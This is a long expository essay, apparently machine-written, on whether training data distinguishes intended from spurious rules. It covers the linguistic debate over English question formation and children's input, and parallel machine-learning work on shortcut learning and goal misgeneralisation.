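# Whether training data contains enough evidence to separate intended generalisations from spurious ones

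## When training data fits more than one rule

Children learning a language and computer programs trained on data both have to infer, from examples, a rule that also covers new cases. The examples alone never determine that rule, because different rules can agree on every example and disagree on other cases. A set of examples can therefore be enormous and still lack the ones that would show which rule the program's designer wanted, or which rule adult speakers follow. Linguists have argued since the 1960s about how often children hear such examples and how they manage without them. Machine learning researchers now ask the same questions about neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting large numbers of weights until their output matches their training data.

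### Two rules for one question

English speakers turn the statement "The dog is hungry" into the question "Is the dog hungry?" by moving "is" to the front. Linguists class "is" here as an auxiliary, one of a small group of verbs (such as "can", "will", "does" and "has") that speakers move in this way. A learner could explain the pattern with at least two rules. One is to move the first auxiliary in the statement to the front. The other is to move the auxiliary of the main clause, which is the one that follows the whole subject, however long the subject is. "The dog is hungry" contains only one auxiliary, so both rules produce the same question.

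Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, reproduce the sentences that the linguist Noam Chomsky used in 1971 to distinguish the two rules. "The dog that is in the corner is hungry" has two auxiliaries, the first in a relative clause within the subject ("that is in the corner") and the second in the main clause. Fronting the main-clause auxiliary gives "Is the dog that is in the corner hungry?", which is grammatical. Fronting the first auxiliary gives "Is the dog that in the corner is hungry?", which no adult speaker would accept. Both rules form the correct question from "The dog in the corner is hungry", because it has only one auxiliary despite its five-word subject.

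In this example, the main-clause rule is the intended generalisation, which adult speakers follow. The first-auxiliary rule is a spurious alternative that fits nearly all the questions a child hears but fails on others. "Is the dog hungry?" is an ambiguous example because the two rules agree on it, while "Is the dog that is in the corner hungry?" is a disambiguating example because they don't. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) makes the same distinction for neural networks' training data, using "unambiguous" for examples where only the main-clause rule gives the grammatical question.

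The example is famous partly because the wrong rule looks easier. Chomsky (1980), in *Initial States and Steady States*, pointed out that a learner can apply "leftmost" knowing only the words and their order. To apply "follows the first noun phrase", the learner must first group "the man who is tall" into a unit, and nothing in the stream of sound marks where that unit ends. He suggested that a scientist from Mars would try "leftmost" first, but children apparently do not. Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, cite an experiment by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama, who told children between three and five years old to "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy". None of the children moved the "is" in the relative clause to the front and left a gap in its place.

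### Why a finite data set fits many rules

Comparing only two rules is a simplification. As Legate and Yang observe, "front the last auxiliary" also fits the simple questions, and so does a rule that fronts the auxiliary in a prime-numbered position ("is" is the third word of "The dog is hungry"). An example that rules out one unintended rule may not rule out another. The sentence about the dog in the corner rules out the first-auxiliary rule but not the last-auxiliary rule, because its main-clause auxiliary comes last. A question such as "Is the dog chasing a cat that is hungry?" rules out the last-auxiliary rule, because the main-clause auxiliary comes first.

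If a rule fits the data, changing its answer for one input that the data do not contain gives a different rule that fits equally well. For rules that sort inputs into "yes" and "no", if there are *n* possible inputs and the training data label *m* of them, 2^(*n* − *m*) rules agree with all the data, because each unlabelled input can go either way. Twenty unlabelled inputs leave more than a million rules. English has no longest sentence, so there is no limit to the number of rules that fit a child's experience of it. In such cases, linguists and philosophers say that the data underdetermine the rule.

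Most of these rules are absurd, and no child or network would arrive at them. Learners avoid them because of inductive bias, a learner's preference among rules that fit its data equally well. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, illustrate the idea with an invented word. Someone points to a blue triangle and calls it a "blick". A learner inclined to generalise by shape will conclude that "blick" means triangle, while one inclined to generalise by colour will conclude that it means blue object, and both conclusions fit the example.

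A bias can come from the learner's design. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star in the training pictures was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions instead of the shapes, and it did no better than guessing when the researchers moved the objects. It was fully connected, meaning each unit in one layer receives input from every unit in the layer before. A convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors everywhere in a picture, could not have taken this shortcut. A bias can also come from earlier learning. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, found that the more text a language model had already processed, the stronger its preference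 for grammatical rules over superficial ones, such as whether "the" comes before "a".

No data set is sufficient for every conceivable learner. DuSell and Cotterell (2025) note in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* that, for any training set, one could contrive a learning algorithm that ignores whatever hints the set contains. They add that simplicity is not a neutral way to choose between rules, because which rule counts as simple depends on how the learner represents rules. Whether the evidence is adequate therefore always depends on both the data and the learner.

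### Good scores with the wrong rule

The usual check on a trained model would not catch any of this. Researchers split their data at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other, so the test examples are new but of the same sort. If the training part has no disambiguating examples, the test part will almost certainly have few or none, and a model with the spurious rule will score about the same as a model with the intended one. Geirhos and colleagues list three rules that all solve the stars and moons task: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Researchers can tell which rule a model uses only by testing it on different pictures, such as ones in which they have changed the size or position of the object.

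McCoy and colleagues found that when training data fit two rules for forming English questions, one that moves the main-clause auxiliary to the front and one that moves the first auxiliary, the rule a network favoured depended on its design and on chance. They generated sentences from an artificial grammar with 75 words and trained networks either to repeat a statement or to turn it into a question. No question in the training data had a relative clause on its subject, so both rules fit. One type of network, the LSTM, which reads a sentence word by word while keeping a running memory, got 94 per cent of the ordinary test sentences exactly right. On sentences where the two rules give different questions, it began with the main-clause auxiliary only 2 per cent of the time, and with the first auxiliary nearly all the rest. (These figures are medians over 100 runs. For the sentences that separate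 the rules, the researchers scored only the first word, because the networks made many unrelated errors further on.) A different network, trained on the same sentences, began with the main-clause auxiliary 78 per cent of the time. For a third design, the figure ranged from 17 to 90 per cent when the researchers changed only the random starting weights and the order of the examples.

The same thing happens outside grammar. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents it in fields from medical imaging to genomics. One training procedure can produce many models that have equally good test scores but may behave very differently in use.

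The same ambiguity can arise when a learner chooses actions rather than producing labels or sentences. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) describe a simulated mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" require the same moves in nearly every maze, so a mouse that heads for the corner collects almost all the available reward. Only a maze with the cheese somewhere else distinguishes the two goals.

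### Corpora and stages of training

A corpus is a collection of text or transcribed speech, anything from one family's recorded conversations to billions of web pages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict words across a very large corpus. Fine-tuning continues training that network on a smaller data set, usually for one task. Post-training uses example answers and rewards to turn a pretrained model of raw text into an assistant.

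The data at each stage of training can be ambiguous in its own way. A network carries its biases from pretraining into fine-tuning, where a few thousand examples may again fit several rules. In post-training, the data often leave the scope of a behaviour unclear. According to *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026), they show that a behaviour should occur but rarely show where it should stop. In one example from the paper, the requests in a set of programming data all happen to use unusually formal vocabulary. A model might learn from them to treat a formal tone as a request for code.

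### From Chomsky to machine learning

Chomsky first mentioned the structure of the question rule in 1965. He used it for what became known as the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. The argument is that children behave as though they never consider the first-auxiliary rule, but they hardly ever encounter sentences that would refute it, so something innate must exclude it. The second step is a claim about frequency, and Chomsky put it strongly: "you can easily live your whole life without ever producing a relevant example".

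Pullum and Scholz objected that nobody had checked whether the sentences that distinguish the rules were so rare. They also noticed that if the sentences were that rare, some adults could have learned the wrong rule without anyone catching them, which would weaken the rest of the argument. Legate and Yang replied in the same journal that finding some of these sentences does not show that there are enough of them. Berwick, Pietroski and colleagues, including Chomsky, moved the emphasis from word order to meaning in *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited* (2011). English speakers can understand "Can eagles that fly eat?" only as asking whether the eagles can eat, not whether eagles that can fly do eat. Berwick and colleagues argue that experience alone does not explain how speakers come to know this.

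Machine-learning researchers have several names for this problem. Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut learning" for learning any rule that does well on standard tests but fails under changed conditions. A spurious correlation is the pattern in the data that makes a shortcut possible. For instance, cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, and a network that has learned to detect grass will miss a cow on a beach. Goal misgeneralisation is the equivalent problem in agents, which are programs that act to earn rewards. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for an agent that keeps its skills in a new setting but applies them to the wrong goal. In one of its experiments, which *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) later repeated, an agent learned to play a video game in which the coin always lay at the end of the level. When the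 researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and mostly ignored the coin.

Linguists wanted to explain how children learn the right rule from what looked like too little evidence, while engineers wanted to explain why their models learn the wrong one from a great deal of data. Since about 2018, some researchers have studied both problems together by giving neural networks the linguists' sentences. DuSell and Cotterell, summarising results up to 2025, report that common network designs mostly fail to adopt the main-clause rule from ambiguous data, except under special conditions such as very large amounts of pretraining.

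### Four questions in one

Whether training data contain enough evidence for the intended rule is four questions in one, and people have often switched between them when arguing about it.

Yes-or-no questions with a relative clause on the subject are clearly evidence against the first-auxiliary rule. Questions like "Where's the other dolly that was in here?", which comes from a recorded conversation between a small child and her caretakers, are a less clear case. Pullum and Scholz count them as evidence against the rule, while Legate and Yang think they are probably informative but are not certain. Whether to count them matters a lot because they are far more common in speech to children than the yes-or-no questions.

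The rate at which examples that separate the rules occur depends on what they are counted against. A type of question that makes up a tiny share of all sentences makes up a larger share of all questions. A patient reader can count every case in one child's transcripts, but nobody can read through a language model's pretraining corpus, so there the rate has to come from samples or automatic searches.

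Legate and Yang conceded in 2002 that linguists were far from being able to say how many disambiguating examples a child needs. Researchers can experiment with neural networks, however. Warstadt and colleagues, for example, replaced between 0.1 and 1 per cent of an ambiguous training set with disambiguating examples and checked whether the model changed its rule.

Other data may be able to take the place of cases on which the two rules disagree. A child hears many sentences that are not questions, and some of them may make the main-clause rule more probable. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) notes that many types of sentence could provide evidence that English grammar as a whole works with phrases inside phrases. A learner that inferred this from statements might apply it to questions too. To test this, the study compared networks trained only to form questions with networks that had first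 learned to predict the next word in ordinary speech to children.

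## What makes an example disambiguating

To count disambiguating examples, researchers need a definition strict enough that two people would sort sentences the same way. Suppose two rules, *h*₀ and *h*₁, each turn an input into an output. For English questions, the input is a statement and the output is the matching question; *h*₀ is the first-auxiliary rule, and *h*₁ is the main-clause rule, which adult speakers follow. An example with input *x* disambiguates between the rules if *h*₀(*x*) and *h*₁(*x*) differ and the learner observes the correct output, *h*₁(*x*).

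The second condition is easy to overlook. A child who hears "The dog that is in the corner is hungry" has heard a sentence that the rules would turn into different questions. But the child has not heard the correct question, so the example does not show which rule produces it.

Children also have a harder task than the networks that McCoy and colleagues trained. Those networks received the statement and the question together, whereas a child usually hears only the question and has to work out which statement it matches. In "Is the dog that is in the corner hungry?", the relative clause still has its "is" but there is none before "hungry", so the "is" at the front must have come from there. Linguists disagree about several of the sentences discussed below because a child could reconstruct the statement in more than one way.

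### One example, several rivals

A sentence is disambiguating only relative to a pair of rules. As the previous section showed, a relative clause on the subject rules out the first-auxiliary rule but not the last-auxiliary rule. Legate and Yang list another rule that fits simple questions, which is to front the first auxiliary that follows the first noun phrase. It is so close to the correct rule that they later use it as the correct rule. It gives the right question for "The dog that is in the corner is hungry", as long as the learner takes the first noun phrase to be everything up to "corner".

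*On the poverty of the challenge* (Lasnik and Uriagereka, 2002) contains a question that helps separate the main-clause rule from the rule of fronting the next auxiliary after the first complete noun phrase: "Will those who are coming and those who are not coming raise their hands?" If the first noun phrase in the matching statement is "those who are coming", the next auxiliary is the "are" of "are not coming", and fronting it gives the ungrammatical "Are those who are coming and those who not coming will raise their hands?" However, a learner who takes the whole of "those who are coming and those who are not coming" as the first noun phrase will front "will" and get the question right. The sentence therefore rules out only one of the two rules that "first noun phrase" can describe.

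A count of the disambiguating examples in a corpus means little until its author specifies the rival generalisation exactly. Pullum and Scholz looked only for evidence against the first-auxiliary rule. Legate and Yang object that a child who learns purely from data would have to eliminate all the other rivals too. This is fair, but no finite corpus could rule out every rival. In practice, it is worth counting examples only against the rivals that a given learner is at all likely to adopt.

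### When the rival permits both answers

Some rival generalisations are consistent with every example of the intended rule. Freidin (1991), in *Linguistic theory and language acquisition*, raised this problem for the question rule. Hearing "Is the dog that is in the corner hungry?" shows a learner that speakers can front the main-clause auxiliary, but not that they can't front the one in the relative clause. A learner might conclude that English speakers may front any auxiliary, and would then also accept "Is the dog that in the corner is hungry?" Pullum and Scholz called the point interesting but set it aside, since they were asking only whether such sentences are rare. Lasnik and Uriagereka based their reply on Freidin's point.

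The definition above hides the problem because it assumes that a rule gives exactly one output, whereas "front any auxiliary" can give several. If *H*(*x*) is the set of questions that a rule permits for the statement *x*, then hearing a question *y* refutes the rule only if *y* is not in *H*(*x*). For "front any auxiliary", *H*(*x*) always contains the question formed by fronting the main-clause auxiliary, so nothing that a competent speaker says will refute the rule. Lasnik and Uriagereka conclude that no number of correct sentences would be enough to rule it out.

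They add other rivals, such as fronting the first auxiliary after a change of intonation. These are less of a threat because each rule allows only one question per sentence, so another sentence can refute it, as the one about those who are coming and those who are not refutes the noun-phrase rule. Lasnik and Uriagereka reply that the learner could always think up something more bizarre. In *Searching for arguments to support linguistic nativism*, Scholz and Pullum answer that this is an argument from the underdetermination of theory by evidence, not from the poverty of the stimulus. They seem to be right, since an argument that works no matter how many sentences children hear cannot support the claim that children hear too few.

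Still, adults reject "Is the dog that in the corner is hungry?", and something must lead them to. Telling learners that the sentence is wrong would be enough, but Lasnik and Uriagereka note that linguists widely assume children don't get such correction. The designer of a training set can often supply it by including bad outputs and labelling them as bad.

A learner might instead assume that each statement has only one question formed by fronting an auxiliary, so that hearing one rules out the rest. The assumption has to be this narrow because a statement can be turned into a question in other ways. In *Exploring the richness of the stimulus*, Sampson (2002) argues that in conversation people would more naturally say "Is he happy, the boy who's watching Mickey Mouse?" or "The boy who's watching Mickey Mouse is happy, isn't he?"

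The absence of the bad sentences can also count against the permissive rule. *Learning the unlearnable* (Regier and Gahl, 2004) used this idea to explain how children learn the word "one", and it also applies to questions. Suppose that speakers who could front either of two auxiliaries would choose each half the time. The chance that they would front the main-clause auxiliary in ten such questions in a row is 1 in 1,024, whereas the main-clause rule makes it certain. If they would choose the other auxiliary only one time in ten, the chance is about 1 in 3, and ten examples are weak evidence. A network that learns to predict the question word by word does something similar without being designed to, because raising the probability of the question it sees lowers the total probability of all the others. For learners like these, the examples are still useful evidence despite Freidin's objection,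 but one is not enough, so their frequency matters.

### Sentences that count only on some readings

A wh-question, which begins with a word like "what", "where" or "how", is evidence about yes-or-no questions only if the learner uses the same fronting rule for both, which seems likely but is an assumption. Pullum and Scholz give the example "How could anyone who was awake not hear that?" If you remove "how", the rest has the form of a yes-or-no question with "could" at the front. A learner with the first-auxiliary rule would have expected "How was anyone who awake could not hear that?"

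Whether a question separates the rules can also depend on what counts as an auxiliary. An adult asked a small girl called Nina, "Where's the little red duck that Nonna sent you?" The matching statement, "The little red duck that Nonna sent you is there", contains only one auxiliary word, so a child who always fronted the first auxiliary word would get the question right. Legate and Yang still count it as evidence, and Pullum and Scholz count a similar question from a television comedy, "Where's the application Mork promised to fill out?" Pullum and Scholz treat the past tense of "promised" as a hidden auxiliary, which would surface as "did" if the learner fronted it: "Where did the application Mork promise to fill out is?" On that analysis, the question does separate the rules, but the rule it refutes is more abstract than the word-based one that made auxiliary fronting a famous example.

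Pullum and Scholz, following earlier work by Sampson, also count sentences like "If you don't need this, can I have it?" as disambiguating, because the first auxiliary in the matching statement, "If you don't need this, I can have it", is "don't". Legate and Yang reply that children can hear where a new clause begins, perhaps from sound alone, and may treat it as a fresh start. If so, the input is just "I can have it", which has one auxiliary, and the example is ambiguous. Pullum and Scholz had conceded that the answer is trivial for anyone who knows where the clauses divide. The reply in effect replaces the rival rule "front the first auxiliary" with "front the first auxiliary since the last break", which the sentence does not refute.

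Unscripted speech makes it even harder to tell where one clause depends on another. Sampson found "If you like, ain't you got none?" in a corpus of recorded British conversation. The speaker may have been asking whether someone who liked something had none of it, or she may have begun an offer ("if you like, I'll...") and switched to a separate question. Sampson classed the example as debatable because the surrounding conversation doesn't show which she meant.

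"What's that you're drawing?" is grammatically ambiguous. If the subject is "that you're drawing", the speaker has moved "is" past it and left the first auxiliary, the "are" in "you're", in place. But Legate and Yang point out that a child might take "what" as the subject, in which case nothing has moved and the question is no evidence about which auxiliary moves. They have the same doubt about "What is the animal that says cockadoodledoo?" but not about questions with "where", which can't be a subject in the same way. Context can resolve the ambiguity. When a boy called Adam said that something was the funniest bird he ever saw, his mother asked, "What is the funniest bird you ever saw?" She was asking him to identify the thing he had just mentioned, so "what" was the subject, and Legate and Yang left her question out.

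The following table compares eight questions with two rivals, assuming that each statement has only one question formed by fronting.

| Question | Does it rule out "front the first auxiliary"? | Does it rule out "front the last auxiliary"? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the dog hungry? | No | No |
| Is the dog that is in the corner hungry? | Yes | No |
| Is the dog chasing a cat that is hungry? | No | Yes |
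| Is the dog that is in the corner chasing a cat that is hungry? | Yes | Yes |
| How could anyone who was awake not hear that? | Yes, if one rule forms both yes-or-no and wh-questions | No |
| Where's the little red duck that Nonna sent you? | Only if the past tense of "sent" counts as an auxiliary | No |
| If you don't need this, can I have it? | Only if the learner treats both clauses as one string | No |
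| What's that you're drawing? | Only if the learner takes "that you're drawing" as the subject | No |

None of the disputed sentences rules out the last-auxiliary rule. But that rule is probably easier to refute in practice, because a relative clause at the end of a sentence refutes it and, as Sampson notes, English speakers prefer to put long phrases there.

For some rules, the words of an example are never enough to show which rule is right. In "John has a blue glass but Alice doesn't have one", "one" could stand for "glass" or "blue glass". The linguist C. L. Baker argued in 1978 that to learn that "one" can stand for more than a noun, a child would have to hear such a sentence when Alice visibly had a glass of another colour. He thought this too unusual to rely on. Pullum and Scholz answer that the context need only make one reading much more plausible. In Oscar Wilde's *The Importance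 of Being Earnest*, Lady Bracknell cannot recall the General's Christian name, but has "no doubt he had one". She knows his surname, so she must mean a Christian name and not just a name. For a rule like this, the input *x* has to include the situation as well as the sentence, and a search for particular words cannot separate disambiguating examples from ambiguous ones.

Tests of what a learner knows can be ambiguous in the same way as training data. In Crain and Nakayama's experiment, some children asked questions like "Is the boy who's watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" Neither original "is" was removed, so the one at the front could be a copy of either, and the question doesn't show which rule the child was using. A test statement with two different auxiliaries, such as "is" and "can", would show which one the child had copied.

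### Mazes that separate two goals

An agent's goal, unlike a question rule, usually allows several equally good answers, since a simulated mouse may have more than one shortest route to its cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore define disambiguation in terms of sets. They call each maze layout a level, θ, and an agent's way of choosing its moves a policy. The true goal, *R*, is the one the designer intends ("go to the cheese"). The proxy goal, *P*, is a spurious alternative ("go to the corner"). Let Π(*R*, θ) be the set of policies that earn the highest expected reward in level θ under the true goal, and Π(*P*, θ) the set that earn the highest under the proxy. A level is *non-distinguishing* if

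Π(*P*, θ) ⊆ Π(*R*, θ).

This means that any optimal way to pursue the proxy goal is also an optimal way to pursue the true goal. If the cheese is in the corner, a mouse that takes a shortest route to the corner also takes a shortest route to the cheese.

To define the opposite case, let Π_C(*R*, θ) be the set of policies whose expected reward under the true goal is within *C* of the best possible. A level is *C-distinguishing* if

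Π(*P*, θ) ⊈ Π_C(*R*, θ).

This means that in at least one of the best ways of reaching the corner, the mouse loses more than *C* in reward for cheese. When *C* is zero, every level falls into one class or the other. When *C* is larger, some levels belong to neither, because the mouse loses some of that reward by pursuing the proxy, but never more than *C*. The sentences had no such scale, because a learner's question either matched the adult one or didn't.

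The definitions deliberately treat the two goals differently. Suppose the only path to the corner of a maze runs over the cheese, which the mouse eats by stepping on it. A mouse that heads straight for the corner gets the cheese as soon as any mouse could, so the level is non-distinguishing. A symmetric definition would count the maze as separating the two goals, because a mouse that stops at the cheese does perfectly under the true goal and fails under the proxy. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues want to know whether training would penalise the corner-seeking mouse, and in this maze it never would.

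Their full term is "possibly proxy *C*-distinguishing", because a level may penalise some corner-seeking policies and not others. If there are two equally short routes to the corner and the cheese lies on one of them, a mouse that happens to prefer that route collects all the reward, while one that takes the other route gets less. Linguists assume children don't receive this sort of correction. An agent receives it only for what it actually does, so the level can leave a wrong goal in place if the mouse already tends to take the route with the cheese.

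With these definitions, the rate of disambiguating examples is α, the probability that a training level is *C*-distinguishing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues are most concerned about cases where α is close to zero but β, the corresponding probability in use, is close to one.

### Parsing and correct labels

Anyone who counts disambiguating examples assumes that the learner can parse them. A toddler who catches only "Is the dog... hungry?" has heard an ambiguous example, even if the transcript contains the full, disambiguating sentence. Pullum and Scholz distinguish input, the sentences spoken near a child, from uptake, the ones the child pays attention to. Counting examples in transcripts measures part of the input but does not measure uptake.

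Even a learner that attends to an example can use it to choose between two rules only if it can represent both. Lasnik and Uriagereka point out that a child can consider the first-auxiliary rule knowing little more than that "is" is an auxiliary, but to consider the main-clause rule, the child must already be able to tell the main clause from a clause inside the subject. Their argument shows that the child needs this knowledge before using the example, but not that the knowledge is innate, since the child might have learned about clauses from other sentences.

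The count also assumes that the label is right. In 1999, a native speaker talking to Sampson produced the question "Am what I doing is worthwhile?", moving "am" to the front from the clause inside the subject. A search for questions with such a clause would include hers, but it would give a child evidence for the wrong rule. Sampson thought the slip very unusual, and a few like it would do little harm among many correct examples, but they matter more when correct examples are scarce. If a tenth of the relevant questions followed the wrong rule, each correct one would favour the main-clause rule by only nine to one.

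Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly make the same assumption, that the reward is reliable in distinguishing levels. For example, if the cheese in a maze is away from the corner, they assume the mouse is rewarded for reaching the cheese. They acknowledge that in practice a designer may have specified the reward wrongly for exactly these unusual cases. They suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain in rare distinguishing levels and still look for ways to encourage safe behaviour there.

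## Counting disambiguating sentences in speech to children

In a debate published in 1980, Chomsky said that a person could live all or most of their life without encountering a sentence that separates the two question rules. He gave no figures. He said that proving this properly would require a complete record of the person's experience, and that "nobody in his right mind would try to do it". Linguists can still count the disambiguating sentences in a sample of what adults say to children, and use it to estimate how many a child hears by a given age. Most of the method comes from an exchange in 2002 over this one rule.

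### What the argument has to show

Pullum and Scholz complained that many people cited the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument but nobody had properly set it out. In their version, a linguist who wants to use it has five jobs:

1. Describe exactly what children supposedly know.
2. Specify a set of sentences that would support the idea that children learned it from data alone.
3. Give a reason to think that a learner who relied on data alone could not manage without those sentences.
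4. Show that children do not hear them.
5. Show that children come to know the rule anyway.

They illustrate the scheme with a deliberately silly case, the phrase "by and large". No other English phrase is built like it, so nobody could work out from the rest of the language that "By and large, things are fine" is grammatical. If someone who had never heard the phrase accepted that sentence and rejected "by and small", a linguist would have all the evidence the argument requires.

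Real cases can fail at any of the five points. Peter Gordon reported in 1986 that children between three and six would say "mice-eater" but not "rats-eater". In the million-word Brown corpus, he found only three compounds that began with an irregular plural like "mice", and 153 that began with the singular forms of the same words. He thought three was too few for children to learn from examples that such compounds are possible. Pullum and Scholz replied that the rule the children had supposedly mastered, that a regular plural can't begin a compound, isn't a rule of English, since speakers do say "chemicals-maker" and "securities-dealer".

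The question rule is a better case. Linguists agree on what adults know and, roughly, on which sentences would teach it. Pullum and Scholz did not dispute that a learner who relied on data would need some of those sentences. *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation* (Crain and Nakayama, 1987) had supplied evidence that children learn the rule. Nobody had done the remaining job, the fourth.

Pullum and Scholz also had to decide what "do not hear them" should mean. Sampson had argued in 1989 that children cannot know a rule for which there is no evidence at all, because then linguists could not know it either. If linguists learned the rule from examples, then examples exist. If they say they were born knowing it, they are assuming what they set out to prove. Pullum and Scholz thought the argument for innate knowledge survived in a weaker form. A linguist who searched hard might find the sentences,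 but they might come up too rarely in conversation for every child to be sure of hearing them, so the argument depends on how often they occur.

### Searching a newspaper, a play and a child's transcripts

Pullum and Scholz started with a collection of *Wall Street Journal* text from the late 1980s that contains about 23,000 questions. The fifteenth question was "How fundamental are the changes these events portend?", which separates the rules if the learner treats the tense of "portend" as a hidden auxiliary. The 180th was "Is what I'm doing in the shareholders' best interest?", which has two visible auxiliaries and is the type Chomsky had in mind. Legate and Yang counted five disambiguating examples in the first 500, or 1 per cent.

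They then searched *The Importance of Being Earnest*, chosen only because they had an electronic copy, and found Lady Bracknell asking "Who is that young person whose hand my nephew Algernon is now holding". (This example is doubtful, since a learner might take "who" as the subject.) They found two more in a script of the television comedy *Mork and Mindy*. Finally, they opened one transcript file from the psychologist Patrick Suppes's early 1970s recordings of a girl named Nina talking with her caretakers. Nina was just over two in that session, and the adults asked her three disambiguating questions, including "Where's the little blue crib that was in the house before?"

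These searches refute the claim that one could go over a vast amount of data without finding a single case. They are much weaker evidence of how often children hear such sentences. Pullum and Scholz mostly looked until they found an example, and they did not report how many sentences they had looked through in the play, the scripts or the Nina file. They called the work a set of pilot studies.

To estimate how many disambiguating questions a child hears, Pullum and Scholz used figures from Betty Hart and Todd Risley, who followed 42 American children from age one to age three. Hart and Risley estimated that by age three a child had heard 30 million words in a professional family, 20 million in a working-class family, and 10 million in a family on welfare. Pullum and Scholz took the lowest figure, which gives 2.5 million utterances at an average of 4 words each. About 30 per cent of what parents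 said to their children was questions, so the child hears 750,000 questions. If 1 per cent of those are disambiguating, the child has heard 7,500 by age three. Even if the 1 per cent is ten times too high, the child has heard 750, and Pullum and Scholz asked why that should not be enough.

The 1 per cent figure is the least reliable of these numbers because it seems to have come mainly from the newspaper, and journalists do not write the way parents talk to toddlers. The other numbers came from recordings made in homes.

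### Complete counts for two children

Legate and Yang searched all 56 files of Nina's transcripts, which contain 46,499 adult sentences, including 20,651 questions. None of the questions is a yes-or-no question with a relative clause in its subject. Fourteen are disambiguating wh-questions, nine of which begin with "where". Examples include "Where are the kitty cats that Frank sent you?" and "What color was the other little kitty cat that came to visit?"

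The file that Pullum and Scholz chose contains four of the fourteen questions, which is one more than they had noticed and more than any of the other 55 files contains. Forty-six of the files contain none, so they would most likely have found none in a file chosen at random.

The transcripts of a boy called Adam contained 20,372 sentences, including 8,889 questions. Four of these were disambiguating wh-questions, and again there were no disambiguating yes-or-no questions. Legate and Yang concluded that such sentences are rare enough to be negligible, and that Chomsky had not exaggerated.

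### Dividing by questions or by sentences

Legate and Yang give Nina's rate as 0.068 per cent and say that it is "40 times lower" than 1.2 per cent, the rate of the evidence for a different piece of grammar that children master at about the same age. The two percentages have different denominators. Nina's rate is 14 out of 20,651 questions, while the 1.2 per cent comes from 140 examples in a sample of 11,214 adult sentences of all kinds. The printed figures differ by a factor of about 18. The factor of 40 is right if Nina's rate is also calculated as a share of sentences, which gives 14 out of 46,499, or 0.030 per cent, but Legate and Yang don't print that rate.

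The slip does not hurt Legate and Yang's case, because the correct comparison is more damaging to Pullum and Scholz. But Legate and Yang also changed the denominator of Pullum and Scholz's estimate. Pullum and Scholz wrote that at least 1 per cent of *questions* were disambiguating. Legate and Yang reported this as 0.1 to 1 per cent of "all input sentences", and called it a gross overestimate. If three in ten utterances are questions, 0.1 to 1 per cent of questions is only 0.03 to 0.3 per cent of sentences. Legate and Yang's own rate for Nina is at the bottom of that range.

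The last column of the table makes the figures comparable by applying each share of sentences to the 2.5 million utterances that Pullum and Scholz assumed.

| Source of the rate | Share of questions | Share of sentences | Examples heard by age three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pullum and Scholz, main estimate | 1% | 0.3% | 7,500 |
| Pullum and Scholz, if wrong by a factor of ten | 0.1% | 0.03% | 750 |
| Legate and Yang, Nina (14 examples) | 0.068% | 0.030% | about 750 |
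| Legate and Yang, Adam (4 examples) | 0.045% | 0.020% | about 490 |
| Nina and Adam together (18 examples) | 0.061% | 0.027% | about 670 |

Legate and Yang's count therefore shows that the main estimate was about ten times too high, as Pullum and Scholz had allowed it might be, and it almost exactly matches their fallback figure. The match is partly luck. If we apply Nina's rate per question to the assumed 750,000 questions, we get about 510 examples instead of 750, because 44 per cent of the adult sentences in her transcripts are questions, rather than 30 per cent. Still, the two sides differ much less about the number than their language suggests. They disagree about whether several hundred examples are enough.

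Seven hundred and fifty examples in three years is about five a week. Legate and Yang call this rate negligible, meaning that the evidence is "not reliably available for every human child". That is hard to reconcile with five examples a week, unless children differ enormously in what they hear. It would be more defensible to object that five a week is too few to learn from. The examples are also all wh-questions, which count as evidence only if the child uses the same fronting rule for wh-questions and yes/no questions.

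### How far to trust fourteen sentences

Fourteen is a small count, and another sample of 46,499 sentences spoken to Nina would have given a different one. If disambiguating questions occur independently and at a steady rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for rare events. A count of 14 then gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 7.7 to 23.5 for the expected number in a sample of this size. That is 0.016 to 0.051 per cent of sentences, or 410 to 1,260 examples in 2.5 million utterances. This range includes 750 but is far below 7,500. Adam's four examples give an interval of 1.1 to 10.2, or 130 to 1,260 examples in 2.5 million utterances, so there is no sign that the underlying rates differed between the two children.

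But the examples are not independent. An adult helping to look for one doll that was here a moment ago is likely to ask about another soon after, and four of Nina's fourteen examples come from a single session. If we treat the 56 files as equally long, the variance in examples per file is about 1.8 times what a Poisson distribution predicts. The fourteen sentences then carry about as much information as eight independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 350 to 1,500.

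A count of zero needs the same care. If yes-or-no examples make up a share *r* of all sentences, the chance of finding none in *n* sentences is

(1 − *r*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*rn*),

which falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3. The transcripts of Nina and Adam contain 66,871 sentences between them, so finding none is compatible with any rate up to about 3 in 66,871. At that rate, a child would hear about 110 yes-or-no examples by the age of three. The two sets of transcripts are simply too small to tell such a child from one who hears none.

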